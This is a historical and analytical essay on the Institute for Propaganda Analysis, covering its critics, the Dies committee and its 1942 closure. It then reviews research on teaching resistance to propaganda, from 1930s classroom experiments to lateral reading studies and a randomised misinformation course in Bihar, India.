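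Wood (2021) found in *Propaganda, obviously* that much of what the Institute reported was already public. In September 1938, A&P had published a nationwide advertisement that named Byoir's firm and announced A&P's plan to invest in "groups among consumers, farmers and workers". Byoir's firm had disclosed A&P's support in the press release that launched the New Jersey council, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the $2,000 in August, four months before the Institute did. Neither the Institute nor a judge who later criticised the groups offered any evidence that the campaign had fooled anyone.

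This does not clear A&P entirely. The advertisement did not name particular groups, and a New Jersey shopper whom the council approached may never have read the *Wall Street Journal*, so the Institute's report could have been news to her. Wood calls the company's openness "partial and strategic", which seems about right.

But the Institute taught that propaganda fools people "chiefly because we don't recognize it when we see it", which cannot explain how a campaign won legislative victories while its sponsor advertised its plans. Shoppers who liked A&P's low prices had their own reasons to oppose the tax. Unlike the Associated Farmers, whose name hid its backers, A&P was mostly arguing openly for its own interests. Citizens needed to know whether taxing chain stores was a good idea, and they could not learn that from an exposé of the company's methods, though it could leave them thinking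 that only dupes opposed the tax.

Patman took the idea of a hidden persuader much further, telling Congress in 1940 that Byoir had masterminded Nazi propaganda in America. The press covered the accusation widely, but an FBI investigation cleared Byoir completely.

### Whose propaganda the Institute analysed

Critics also objected to the Institute's choice of campaigns to analyse. Of the fifteen bulletins it published in its first year, two named a particular propagandist in their titles. One dealt with German fascism and the other with the Ford Sunday Evening Hour, a radio programme. No title named a union, a New Deal agency or the Communist Party, although the more general bulletins took some examples from the labour side.

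Hadley Cantril warned Miller in February 1939 that "people like Gallup" were constantly criticising the Institute for "analyzing only the reactionary propaganda". Miller usually answered that reactionary propaganda made up at least 90 percent of the propaganda Americans encountered. Cantril did not dispute the figure, but he thought it would be far-sighted to publish something on the propaganda of the New Deal, the CIO or the Communists.

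The 90 percent figure seems to be an impression, since it depends on whom one calls reactionary and which newspapers one reads. Even if it were accurate, it would not justify the first year's choices. One or two of the fifteen bulletins should then have covered the other 10 percent, and judging by their titles, none did.

The Institute published an analysis of American Communist propaganda on 1 March 1939. Leonard Doob, a board member, had argued against it at length. Two days before publication, he conceded to Miller that "the Institute's reputation demands such an analysis", but he feared "playing into the hands of the Dies committee". Doob thought this House of Representatives committee, led by Martin Dies of Texas, liked to identify anything liberal with Communism.

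Doob was probably right about how opponents would use the bulletin. But he and Cantril were both arguing about the Institute's reputation and its enemies. In the letters Bauer quotes, neither proposed a way to measure which propaganda Americans were seeing or hearing. An outsider would have had reason to distrust the choice of targets whichever man won the argument. One issue published under pressure also does little to balance the list of targets. The Institute could have answered Gallup better with a rule for choosing subjects, such as taking the most widely circulated political material each month, whoever produced it.

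### Bernays, Lerner and *Common Sense*

The publicist Edward Bernays devoted an issue of his newsletter to the Institute in autumn 1937. He called its approach "superficial and unscientific" and ridiculed the idea that one could drain propaganda through a sieve and keep "nuggets of truth". He recommended more empirical study of public opinion and suggested a campaign to promote the symbols of democracy directly. Bernays made his living from propaganda, so he had an interest in denying that anyone could filter it out, but his advice about empirical study was good.

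In his reply, Miller asked who knows what "absolute" truth is, and named Cantril, Beard and the historian James Shotwell as board members devoted to the search for new facts. Bauer notes that Miller was using transfer, one of his own seven devices. The label fits, but it is a weaker criticism than Bauer suggests, because having competent researchers on its board is some evidence that an organisation can do research. The reply is weak mainly because Miller did not describe the research itself.

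A more damaging attack came from liberals who wanted America to help Britain against Hitler. The Institute was analysing the democracies' war propaganda as well as Nazi Germany's. In a 1941 book that Sproule quotes, the columnist Max Lerner accused the Institute of turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who looked for concealed propaganda in every attempt to explain what the Nazis were planning. He thought the resulting "universal skepticism" helped Hitler by producing "collective indecision". The critic Lewis Mumford made similar charges.

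Lerner was describing a general scepticism that did political harm, and propaganda analysis could plausibly produce it. If a student marks name calling in a British speech and then in a German one, her notes on the two look alike, even if the British speaker's name for Hitler is accurate. She needs facts about Germany to tell the speeches apart, and someone already tired of war talk may not look for them. The charge is much less convincing as an account of the whole country. Lerner was giving an impression, and a bulletin with a few thousand subscribers could hardly have paralysed the United States. Many of the million schoolchildren the Institute claimed to have reached were too young to vote.

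*Common Sense*, an anti-Communist magazine with democratic socialist leanings, joined in the accusations early in 1941. Its editor, Alfred Bingham, wrote to Miller in January that the Institute's new editorial director, Clyde Beals, was suspected of Communist connections. His grounds were that Beals had edited the paper of the Newspaper Guild, a journalists' union that Bingham thought followed the Communist Party line. Miller admitted that the Guild had Communist members, but he defended Beals and asked for evidence. According to Bauer, Bingham sent none and published the accusation in February. The unsigned note in his magazine described the Institute as "long charged with being itself a subtle propaganda agency" and predicted that it would now live up to that reputation. Accusing Beals because of his former employer, without citing any slanted work, comes close to the Institute's definition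 of name calling.

### The Dies Committee

The House had set up Dies's committee in May 1938 to investigate propaganda by pro-Nazi groups, but Dies and his colleagues increasingly focused on Communists. Miller at first tried to help the committee. In May 1939 he sent Dies tips about fascist organisations, asked him about Father Coughlin's citizenship, and offered to show him the proofs of the Institute's bulletin on Coughlin.

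Within eight months the Institute had turned against the committee. In a January 1940 bulletin, "Mr. Dies Goes to Town", it argued that many of the committee's witnesses had presented little evidence and a lot of gossip. Kirtley Mather, a Harvard geologist who was then the Institute's president, later signed a letter asking Congress to end the committee's work.

On 21 February 1941 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story headlined "Propaganda Study Instills Skepticism in 1,000,000 Pupils". Two days later the paper reported that the Dies committee was investigating the Institute "to find out what this organization really stands for". J. B. Matthews, Dies's deputy, said members wanted to know who was influencing American students. According to Schiffrin, he also said the inquiry had been under way for two years.

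If Matthews was telling the truth, the inquiry began in about February 1939, before the critical bulletin and even before Miller offered Dies his proofs. In that case, the investigation was not simply revenge. But Matthews had a motive to backdate it, since people don't like to admit to investigating a critic.

The committee gave some of the Institute's targets a chance to respond. Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm working for the steel industry, submitted an affidavit disputing the Institute's account of the industry's part in a violent 1937 strike.

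### Resignations and closure

The board was also dividing. In April 1941 Eduard Lindeman, a former president of the Institute, resigned by letter. He was in "complete accord" with Roosevelt's support for intervention in the war. "I have become a partisan," he wrote, and he thought this ended his usefulness to the Institute.

Lindeman gave the press a different emphasis, complaining that the Institute's April bulletin on strikes and defence profits contained more propaganda than analysis, according to Time's *From Analysis to Propaganda* (1941). "The word millionaire is twice used in a name-calling manner," he said. Paul Douglas, an economist at the University of Chicago, also resigned, because the bulletins were more critical of the administration's policies than he wanted.

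Lindeman applied one of the seven device labels to the Institute itself, but such a label can't show on its own whether calling a man a millionaire was manipulative. The word was relevant information if the writer used it to show that the man stood to profit from a defence contract, but a propaganda device if the writer only wanted readers to dislike him. Douglas's complaint is more straightforward, and it counts against the idea that the Institute was just an arm of the Roosevelt administration. Miller told Time, "Everyone wants the other fellow's propaganda analyzed, but not his own." He had a point, though his own choice of targets in the early years put him in a weak position to make it.

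The Institute published its farewell bulletin on 9 January 1942, a month after the United States entered the war. Its official reason for closing was that, in wartime, people could easily misunderstand "dispassionate analyses" of all propaganda, and opponents of the government's efforts could misuse them. Producing propaganda for the war instead would cast doubt on the Institute's "integrity as a scientific body".

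Miller rejected this explanation. He thought that war made the analysis more necessary, and he gave another reason for stopping: "The simple fact is that the Institute does not have the money." Subscribers were not renewing. He wrote this on 19 November 1941 in response to a draft of the farewell bulletin, so the Institute was preparing to stop publishing at least 18 days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The wartime emergency was therefore not the whole reason, though the board may have expected it. Miller's explanation was also convenient, since it spared him from saying that his board no longer agreed with him.

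The Institute's income was small. At $2 a year, its 4,000 subscribers in 1938 would have paid about $8,000, less than Filene's first gift of $10,000, and the three years of funding he had promised ran only until 1940. The American Jewish Committee and the Whitney Foundation also gave money, but not enough. It is hard to know why readers stopped renewing. Some may have disliked the Institute's politics or its line on the war, and others may have felt that learning the seven devices was enough. The Institute handed its unexpired subscriptions to *Common Sense*, a magazine that had called it a propaganda agency a year earlier, and described the magazine as a "publication of similar aims".

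### Why historians disagree about the failure

Sproule thinks ideology did more than any fault in the teaching to discredit the seven devices. Liberals wanted the public to doubt propaganda while they feared another pointless war, but not once they hoped to rally the country against Hitler. The timing of the attacks by Mumford and Lerner, and of the two resignations, supports him. Academic fashion also changed. Bauer and Nadler (2021), in *Propaganda Analysis revisited*, summarise Sproule's account of a non-partisan but reform-minded field in which scholars asked whose interests a campaign served. Research on media effects, associated with the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, displaced that field because its methods were more refined and it was of more practical use to government agencies and businesses.

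Part of this was a real defect rather than a matter of fashion. The categories overlapped, so researchers could not reliably count the devices in a text.

Schiffrin is also sympathetic, and points to attacks by anti-Communist newspapers and the hostility of William Russell, the dean of Teachers College. Letters in Columbia's archives suggest that Russell was urging Miller to look for another job as early as 1939. The college put Miller on leave in 1943 and dismissed him in 1948, citing a departmental reorganisation. The leave and dismissal cannot have caused a closure in 1942, but the 1939 letters make it likely that Miller had little protection at the college when the attacks came. Miller is the only source for the story that the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst told the college that Miller should "lay off" him.

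In Bauer's account, the trouble lay in the programme itself, which assumed that an informed public would naturally reach progressive conclusions. Since Americans disagreed, the Institute needed an outside cause and found it in propaganda. It then treated opponents of the New Deal as deceivers or their victims, and hardly ever as people who had thought about the same facts and judged them differently. Filene's letters, Miller's remark about conservative readers and a column Miller wrote in 1942 are good evidence for this. In the column, Miller wrote, evidently as a defence, that the Institute had been "biased in favor of democracy from its very inception".

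The Institute's teaching materials are evidence against Bauer's case. In the preface to the first-year volume, the Institute wrote that citizens must reach conclusions while recognising that others, "for whom they have affection and respect", are reaching opposite ones. It told discussion leaders that the purpose was "not to agree or even to arrive at a conclusion". Exercises that had students trace the origins of their own beliefs followed the same principle. People who regarded disagreement only as a failure of reasoning would not have written those instructions. Bauer's case is therefore stronger against the Institute's founders and its choice of campaigns than against what a good teacher could do with its guides.

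Bauer criticizes the Institute for hiding its political values behind words such as "science" and "democracy", not for having them. He wants researchers to state their commitments and argue for them openly. The Institute had in fact printed its four freedoms on the second page of its first bulletin, but it did not admit that reasonable people disputed how to apply them.

Politics and money explain the Institute's closure better than Bauer's argument, which better explains why the charge of bias was so easy to believe. A fairer choice of targets would have weakened Gallup's criticism in 1939, but it probably would not have saved the Institute in 1941, when Lerner complained that it examined the democracies' propaganda as well as Hitler's.

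## Early experiments on teaching students to resist propaganda

The Institute seems to have assumed that the seven devices it identified persuaded people, but it did no research on the question, as Severin and Tankard (1979) note in *Communications Theories*. Other researchers tested whether lessons in propaganda analysis worked. Some measured whether students could recognise propaganda afterwards, and others measured whether it still changed students' attitudes. The results on attitudes were much less encouraging.

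William Biddle's *Propaganda and Education* came out in 1932, five years before the Institute's first bulletin. According to Higuchi's *Critical Thinking Education in the American Propaganda Movement* (2013), Biddle thought that people mature from "autistic" thinking, then a psychologist's term for thought led by wishes, towards critical thinking. He wanted teachers to help this process by building resistance to "organized uncritical thought". Higuchi's summary gives no test scores for Biddle, so we can't tell from it whether the lessons worked.

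### Students who learned to recognise propaganda

Jewett ran an experiment in four Minnesota high schools, testing whether students could distinguish between articles that contained different amounts of propaganda. According to Higuchi, students who had taken the experimental lessons did better than the control groups, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

Jewett's test was harder to pass without skill than a quiz on the names of the devices. A student who had only become suspicious and called every article propaganda would have done badly, because the articles contained different amounts of it. The test therefore resembles a measure of discernment, although the amount of propaganda in an article is not the same as its truth. But a student who sorted the articles correctly might still have been persuaded by the most manipulative one.

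Wayland Osborn studied resistance itself in his doctoral work at the State University of Iowa, *An experiment in teaching resistance to propaganda* (1939). He accepted that critical thinking requires knowledge and intelligence, but he concluded that a person could score well on the usual tests of both and still be very easily swayed by propaganda.

The university has closed its digital copy of the dissertation until 2035, and writers who cite Osborn disagree about what he showed. *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking* (2016), a short history of the National Education Association's work on propaganda and critical thinking, reports that two educators, Howard Anderson and Hilda Taba, cited him in 1942. Both held that teaching students about propagandists' techniques had not made them less susceptible to propaganda. About 25 years later, Follman and Hernandez,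 in *An Investigation of the Effects of Four Critical Thinking Procedures*, listed the same experiment as a "classic" success in improving students' critical thinking.

Both descriptions could be accurate if Osborn's pupils got better at answering questions about arguments while propaganda continued to change their attitudes. His own conclusion fits Taba's reading better, but it is strictly about knowledge and intelligence and is not a finding that the lessons failed. It is also consistent with well-informed pupils having been somewhat less susceptible than the rest.

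Pupils could learn to recognise propaganda techniques and still be persuaded by an article that uses them. For example, a pupil with no opinion about youth curfews might read an article in favour of one. The article describes six recent break-ins, quotes a bishop and says that every decent town already has a curfew. She correctly labels the bishop's quote as a testimonial and the last claim as band wagon. But she has also learned about six break-ins and nothing that counts against a curfew, so her attitude could move towards the article's position even though she remembers her lesson.

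### Attitudes after analysis

Two later experiments tested resistance more directly. In 1944, Rex Collier studied how propaganda affected people's attitudes after they had critically examined it. In 1970, Roy Wood, James Bradac, Sara Barnhart and Edward Kraft studied whether learning about propaganda techniques changed how people reacted to later propaganda. Sproule cites both studies and three other works for the finding that the seven devices "did not reliably prevent" propaganda from changing attitudes.

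That summary covers five works in one sentence and gives no figures for any of them. "Not reliably" is weaker than "never", so the lessons may have helped in some conditions. Still, the two experiments are more persuasive together than either is alone, because they used analysis in different ways.

The people in Collier's experiment had analysed the same propaganda whose effect he was measuring, so his result cannot easily be explained by the common excuse for a disappointing lesson, that students could not apply it to new material. Another weakness of his method is that anyone who analyses propaganda also has to read it closely, perhaps several times.

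Suppose pupils who never see the curfew article give curfews an average rating of 5 on a ten-point scale, and one reading raises the average to 6. Another class spends three lessons analysing the article and also averages 6. The analysis may still have reduced the article's influence, because the class reread the article during those lessons. If that much rereading alone would have raised the average to 7, the analysis lowered it by a point. To find out, the experimenter needs a further class that reads the article just as often without analysing it.

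The experiment by Wood and his colleagues was less vulnerable to this problem, provided their lessons did not use the messages they tested later. It has the opposite weakness, since people might understand a technique in a lesson but miss it in a new message. An experimenter could check for this by asking participants to mark the techniques in the test message and then measuring whether their attitudes had changed. If some participants marked every technique correctly and their attitudes still changed, that would show that recognizing the techniques was not enough to prevent persuasion.

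### Short courses and unsteady scales

In the autumn of 1968, Marsha Trew tried a longer, nine-week course in argumentation at Michigan State University. *An Exploratory Study of the Effects of Training in Argumentation* (Trew, 1969) compared students taking the course with students learning to write business letters. The course did not teach the seven devices, but its stated purpose was to help students "evaluate critically arguments of others".

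At the start and end of term, Trew gave both groups persuasive messages on four topics, varying the quality of the argument and the credibility of the stated source. At the start, she expected students to follow the more credible sources regardless of the argument's quality. After the course, she expected the argumentation students to find a good argument from a less credible source more persuasive than a bad argument from a more credible one.

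This was a better measure of success than resistance alone, because a student who accepted or rejected every message would not have fitted Trew's prediction. Trew was looking for something close to discernment, but based on the quality of an argument rather than its truth.

The prediction failed its statistical test. On one topic, the argumentation students responded significantly more to the credible source and apparently also more to the badly argued message. Trew thought the trends gave her prediction moderate support, but this seems to overstate the evidence.

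She offered three explanations. Her opinion scales were unstable, and their items were not very consistent with one another. Nine weeks may have been too short. She had also assumed that students would use the principles of argument as soon as they learned them, but they may have needed guided practice on persuasive messages.

The problem with the scales is the most convincing of these. Earlier experiments had repeatedly found that credible sources change opinions more than doubtful ones do. Before the course began, Trew could confirm this on only one of her four topics. Scales that mostly failed to detect a well-established effect could easily have failed to detect an effect of the course. Her study therefore provides only weak evidence that training in argument fails, and none that it succeeds. She also compared two existing classes, so the students who signed up for argumentation may have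 differed from the letter writers from the start.

The effect of course length is harder to judge. Trew's nine-week course did not produce the result she wanted, so it is not clear that a few extra lessons would have made the shorter programmes succeed. Only an experiment that gave similar students courses of different lengths could show whether length matters.

The strength of the test message also matters, because a lesson can only protect students from propaganda that would otherwise have worked. Severin and Tankard review later research that in effect tests three of the devices. Credible sources, the basis of a testimonial, typically changed the attitudes of fewer than half the people who received the messages. One-sided messages, a form of card stacking, worked best on people with less education or those who already leaned towards the message. People with more education, or who initially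 disagreed, were more easily persuaded by a message that briefly mentioned the other side's arguments. In experiments relevant to band wagon, group pressure influenced most people's judgements, but the situations were rather contrived.

If a message would normally sway 9 pupils in a class of 30, a lesson that protected a third of those 9 would reduce the number to 6. That would be a worthwhile effect for a teacher, but an experimenter comparing one class that had the lesson with one that did not could not distinguish it from chance.

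Resistance is not always a gain, and better scales and larger classes would not solve this problem. A pupil who recognises every device in the curfew article, checks the break-ins with the police and then decides to support a curfew has done what her teachers asked, but on an attitude scale she looks the same as a pupil who was fooled.

### Taba's objection and the turn to logic

In 1942 Hilda Taba called resistance to propaganda a "merely negative" aim. She argued that it taught students to reduce the influence of harmful outside messages but did little to help them use critical thinking in their own reasoning. For example, a pupil who recognizes the propaganda in the leaflets on both sides of the curfew question still has to decide how to answer it.

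Taba was right to object to the aim, since a student can meet it by believing nobody. Her objection is less fair to the Institute's full programme, which had asked students to trace and defend their own opinions. Criticism of the devices continued long afterwards, and Sproule counts Thomas Steinfatt's 1979 review, *Evaluating Approaches to Propaganda Analysis*, among the critiques.

Taba was writing in the 1942 yearbook of the National Council for the Social Studies, *Teaching Critical Thinking in the Social Studies*. The council was part of the National Education Association. Its 1937 yearbook, *Education Against Propaganda*, had concentrated on propagandists' techniques. Anderson, who edited the 1942 volume, thought that method too narrow.

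Disappointing experiments can explain only part of this change, because Osborn's work was available by 1942 but Collier's was not. Sproule puts more weight on the complaint that the devices encouraged scepticism about everything without separating good propaganda from bad. Many teachers looked for another way to teach critical thinking, and most chose one that avoided powerful persuaders and bitter public disputes. Their students practised relating premises to conclusions in hypothetical or non-political cases.

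A typical exercise might have resembled this invented example: "Everyone on the swimming team can dive. Ruth can dive. Therefore Ruth is on the swimming team." The conclusion doesn't follow, because Ruth may have learned to dive somewhere else. If we knew instead that Ruth was on the team, we could conclude that she can dive.

Exercises like this had several advantages. A teacher could mix sound arguments with unsound ones, so that students who rejected everything got low marks. The answers did not depend on anyone's politics, and steel companies and unions were unlikely to complain about the example about Ruth. Outside the classroom, the skill helps people see that a doubling of burglaries under one mayor does not prove that no family will be safe if she wins again.

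But the same student could reason correctly from a false burglary figure. Logic exercises gave her no practice in finding out whether the figure was true, who had paid for the leaflet or what the leaflet left out. The new lessons also stressed avoiding emotional responses to public issues, but the example about Ruth and the swimming team gave students little to be emotional about. Working through it may not prepare a student to stay calm about her father's strike.

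People could still ask the older questions during the war. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944), a pamphlet in a series for soldiers' discussion groups, told readers to ask who was trying to influence them and why, to compare independent reports to check the facts, and to consider who would benefit if people acted on the message. Soldiers could therefore get advice that many schools had dropped from their lessons, although a pamphlet of general questions was safer than a bulletin about a particular American company.

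Teachers who switched to teaching logic had little evidence that it worked better. In the late 1960s, Follman and Hernandez compared logic lessons with propaganda analysis in twelve schools in Hillsborough County, Florida. In each school, one teacher taught two ninth-grade English classes, and the researchers randomly chose one to get special lessons. Depending on the school, pupils in the chosen class marked propaganda techniques in pieces of writing, played a commercial game about propaganda, worked through a self-teaching logic text, or practised identifying kinds of thinking and values. Most courses took about three weeks.

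The pupils' total scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not rise significantly. Scores did rise on four of its five parts, and the researchers suggested that short lessons might improve some components of critical thinking. But on the part that tested drawing inferences, the untaught classes gained about as much as the taught ones, which weakens that suggestion. Both groups may have improved because they were familiar with the test or because its second version was easier.

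With only three classes for each method, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest advantage for either logic or propaganda analysis. It also included no persuasive message, so it could not show whether any lessons made pupils harder to fool. The pupils seemed to like the game and the logic text more than marking propaganda techniques.

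## Media literacy courses and the habit of checking sources

Neil Postman, a teacher educator who later wrote the bestseller *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, took up propaganda in the 1970s. He defined it as language that invites people to respond emotionally, emphatically, more or less immediately and "in an either-or manner". The media literacy scholar Renee Hobbs describes in *A most mischievous word* (2021) how Postman taught the subject by comparing two texts.

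Postman discussed two texts. One was a letter that the *Indianapolis Star* printed in 1968, written in the imagined voice of a soldier killed in Vietnam and full of emotional appeals for the war. The other was a calm paragraph about George Jackson, a revolutionary prison activist, that played down his criminal record. The letter did not trouble Postman much, because any reader could see its purpose. He objected to the paragraph as propaganda "that attempts to conceal itself as information".

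A student looking for propaganda devices would find many in the letter and might find almost none in the paragraph. Counting labels would therefore rank the two texts in the wrong order by Postman's standard. It is not clear that Postman's students learned to see this, since Hobbs works from Postman's published essay and has to imagine the classroom discussion.

### Protecting students or equipping them

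"Media literacy" became a common name for this kind of teaching only in the 1990s. Its teachers kept the Institute's questions about who made a message, why, and with what techniques. Hobbs and McGee find all five main American concepts of media literacy in the Institute's ABCs of propaganda analysis. That seems generous, because one of those concepts is that each medium has its own "language", and the ABCs deal only with words and symbols.

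Teachers disagreed more about what the lessons were for. Some saw the media as a danger and wanted to protect students from it. The Institute had sounded similar when it called the devices tricks. Others, including the media scholar Henry Jenkins and his colleagues, preferred to teach students to interpret media, play with it and make their own.

Hobbs draws on both sides. She and McGee argue that the internet has made "crap detection" more necessary. But she also wants students to create propaganda for causes they care about, so that they see that propaganda can do good and think about their responsibilities as authors. She admires Postman's model of a teacher who rarely shares political opinions and avoids acting as judge.

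Both aims are hard to test. A student who makes an excellent campaign video has shown that she can persuade people, but not that she can judge other people's persuasion. And as Hilda Taba's criticism implied, a student can protect herself from propaganda by believing nobody.

### One website, read in two ways

Many teachers gave students a checklist for judging websites. A common one is the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). Wineburg and McGrew (2017) argue in *Lateral Reading* that such lists direct students to the features of a site that its owner can most easily fake.

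One of their examples is minimumwage.com, where an article argued that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs for Americans. A student who applied the CRAAP test would find that the site does well on every criterion. The web address dates the article to October 2014, and the subject is the one she is researching. For authority, the "About" page names the Employment Policies Institute, a non-profit research organisation. For accuracy, the article links to the *New York Times* and the *Columbia Journalism Review*. For purpose, the "About" page describes the research as nonpartisan and conducted by independent economists at major universities.

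A professional fact-checker in the study read the same site laterally, meaning she left it to find out who was behind it. She spent six seconds on the article before opening the "About" page, and three seconds on the Employment Policies Institute's home page. She called the institute's self-description "profoundly not helpful" and searched for its name in a new tab. She skipped the first four results and opened an entry on the reference site SourceWatch, which described the organisation as one of several front groups that a public relations firm had created.

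The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited and seen no evidence of an Employment Policies Institute office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story to confirm the quotation. All this took a little over two minutes. The firm was Berman and Company, which lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

She knew that an interested party had written the article and that she should look for other economists' views. But she still did not know whether higher wages raise food prices, just as exposing A&P's publicity campaign could not show whether a tax on chain stores was a good idea.

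### Fact-checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites while thinking aloud. Participants had five minutes to evaluate minimumwage.com. The researchers then told anyone who had not found the site's sponsor to spend up to three more minutes looking.

Another task used two articles on school bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members.

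| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage site: score before the prompt, 0 to 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average time to find the Employment Policies Institute | 51 sec | 3 min 40 sec | 5 min 18 sec |
| Traced the site to Berman and Company | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Judgement of the College's site, 0 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judgement of the Academy's site, 0 to 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

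Historians question the authorship of documents as part of their work, yet seven of the ten commented on the references below the College's article, mostly as a reason to trust it. Students often praised the layout. The fact-checkers also had to recognise the Academy as a sound source, so someone who distrusted every site could not have matched their scores.

Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students who left the page to check a source still searched badly, for example by clicking on the top result. Fact-checkers read through the results before choosing one, which the researchers call "click restraint".

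The study was small, and the fact-checkers already knew a lot about which outlets were reliable. It is good evidence of what skilled people do, but it did not test whether students can learn to do the same in a class.

The American College of Pediatricians objected to the whole method. In its *Commentary on a Stanford University Study* (2017), it called the fact-checkers "opinion checkers" who had looked up its reputation, partly through Wikipedia and advocacy groups, when they should have examined the article and its references. It also complained that the study had not been peer reviewed. (Wineburg and McGrew later published it in the journal *Teachers College Record* as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*.)

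The College was defending itself, but it was partly right. A group with a bad reputation can publish a true statement, and a lateral reader may pick up the biases of whoever she consults. But few readers could check ten references properly in five minutes, and some of what they would find elsewhere is evidence, not just opinion. There is also good reason to be careful with the College's citations, because Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health, complained that it had quoted his book out of context.

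### Short tips in the United States and India

In April 2017 Facebook showed users in 14 countries its "Tips to Spot False News", which included advice to be sceptical of shocking headlines. Guess and colleagues tested versions of these tips in three survey experiments, reported in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020). In each experiment, they showed the tips to a random part of the sample and then asked everyone to rate the accuracy of published headlines.

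The American survey, conducted in late 2018, had 4,907 participants. On a four-point scale, the tips lowered belief in false headlines by 0.20 and belief in mainstream headlines by 0.05. The researchers had expected belief in mainstream news to rise. Because belief in false headlines fell further, discernment, the difference between the two, still improved by 26.5 percent.

In an online survey of 3,273 mostly well-educated Indians, the share who rated false headlines as accurate fell from 49 to 44 percent, while the share who rated mainstream headlines as accurate fell from 63 to 60 percent, so the gap between the two grew by only two points. A third survey, done face to face with 3,744 people in a largely rural part of northern India, found no effect on either kind of headline. Only 11 percent of them used WhatsApp, so most had little practice with online news.

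About three weeks later, the American gain in discernment had shrunk from 0.15 to 0.05 points, and the loss of belief in mainstream news was too small to detect. No measurable effect remained in the Indian online sample.

The tips also had an uneven effect in the United States, lowering belief most in headlines that people already found implausible, including some from mainstream outlets they did not recognize. An honest but obscure newspaper might therefore lose more trust than a famous one. Using records of Americans' web browsing, the researchers estimated that the tips would raise the share of stories people judged correctly from 62.9 to 64.6 percent. This is a small but real gain for a few minutes' reading, and the estimate is based on headlines from 2018.

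A longer lesson was not necessarily better. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, by Sumitra Badrinathan, describes an experiment with 1,224 people during India's 2019 elections. Hour-long, in-person training had no overall effect on participants' ability to identify misinformation.

### A four-month course in Bihar

Badrinathan later helped test a much longer course. For *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) worked with a government agency in Bihar, India's poorest state, and recruited 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. They randomly assigned each village to a course on misinformation or one in conversational English, so that both groups put in similar effort. Each course had four 90-minute classes, held after school in community libraries between November 2023 and March 2024.

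Students in the misinformation course learned about biases, emotional language and ways to verify a claim, and did homework between classes. In one exercise, a student played a child whose parent had shared false health information at a family dinner. Teachers encouraged students to look for the right authority on each subject, such as a community health worker for a medical question, and not to trust a claim just because it came from someone of their own ethnic group. They did not recommend particular news outlets. Only 11.5 percent of the students owned a phone, so most could not have practised lateral reading the way the fact-checkers did.

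In the weeks after the last class, students judged four true and four false health stories, six of which the lessons had not covered. The misinformation group distinguished true stories from false ones better than the English group did, by 0.32 standard deviations. Belief in all four false stories fell, and it fell most for the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19.

Belief in true statements fell slightly too. Amar and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off in a country where prominent news channels have broadcast video-game footage as real combat. That argument does not fit their test very well, because the true statements included "smoking causes lung cancer" and "handwashing prevents infections", and students gain nothing by doubting those.

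About four months later, the researchers surveyed 2,059 of the students again by phone. The gain in discernment on health stories was still 0.26 standard deviations, and the loss of belief in true statements was no longer detectable. Students from the misinformation course were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political stories from the 2024 election, although their teachers had avoided politics.

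The course also seems to have helped students' families. Parents and guardians of its students were 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health stories than those of students in the English group. They may have seen the handouts or helped with the homework. The researchers could not reliably detect an effect on parents' judgment of anything except health stories.

The students' judgement improved, but they did no better than the English group at defining the biases they had studied, so a quiz on terminology would have missed the course's main benefit. Critics of the 1930s lessons had feared the opposite, that students would learn definitions without improving their judgement.

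The experiment could not show which part of the course worked. The two groups also had different teachers. Those who taught about misinformation included journalists, professors and fact-checkers chosen from 400 applicants, and some of the gain may be due to these teachers.

Amar and colleagues believe theirs is the first randomised trial of a sustained classroom course of this kind, so a meta-analysis has little comparable evidence to combine. Pfänder and Altay's recent meta-analysis pools people's judgements of news, not the effects of courses. Its participants were generally good at telling true news from fact-checked false news, so Pfänder and Altay suggest that improving people's motivation may be more useful than teaching them to spot false stories. That seems less convincing for Bihar, where 55 percent of the control group believed that exorcism could cure a snakebite.

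Reviews of health courses suggest modest benefits. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), an American Psychological Association consensus statement, cites a review of school programmes that generally found short-term gains in knowledge and skills. A review of community programmes found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles. Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished.

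### Can lessons in doubt go too far?

The technology researcher danah boyd thinks media literacy can make distrust worse. In *Did Media Literacy Backfire?* (2017), she pointed out that communities disagree about which sources deserve trust. Some dislike the "liberal media", and others see science as contradicting their religion.

Teachers also tell students to "follow the money". A student who does so might find drug advertisements in a newspaper and conclude that drug companies have bought its coverage of vaccines. The fact-checker who investigated minimumwage.com used much the same method but reached a better conclusion.

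In March 2018 boyd told a conference of educators that many forms of critical thinking taught in American schools "are backfiring right now" (Wan, 2018, *danah boyd*). She also warned that media literacy could become "an assertion of authority over epistemology", a way for some people to decide what counts as knowledge for everyone else. In the dispute over the bullying articles, for example, some fact-checkers relied on sources that linked to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which the American College of Pediatricians regards as biased.

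Many scholars disagreed with boyd's speech, including Noula, an education researcher at the London School of Economics. Hobbs's essay on Postman contains a good answer to boyd, though it does not mention her. In the teaching that Hobbs recommends, students hear classmates interpret the same message differently and notice how their own loyalties affect what they see. They learn to question themselves as well as the news, and the teacher does not tell them what to conclude.

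This answer defends good teaching convincingly. But in the text of her talk, boyd complained about "crass versions of critical thinking", and many classrooms may fit that description. Hobbs and McGee themselves suspect that some students in the 1930s just memorised the devices for a test.

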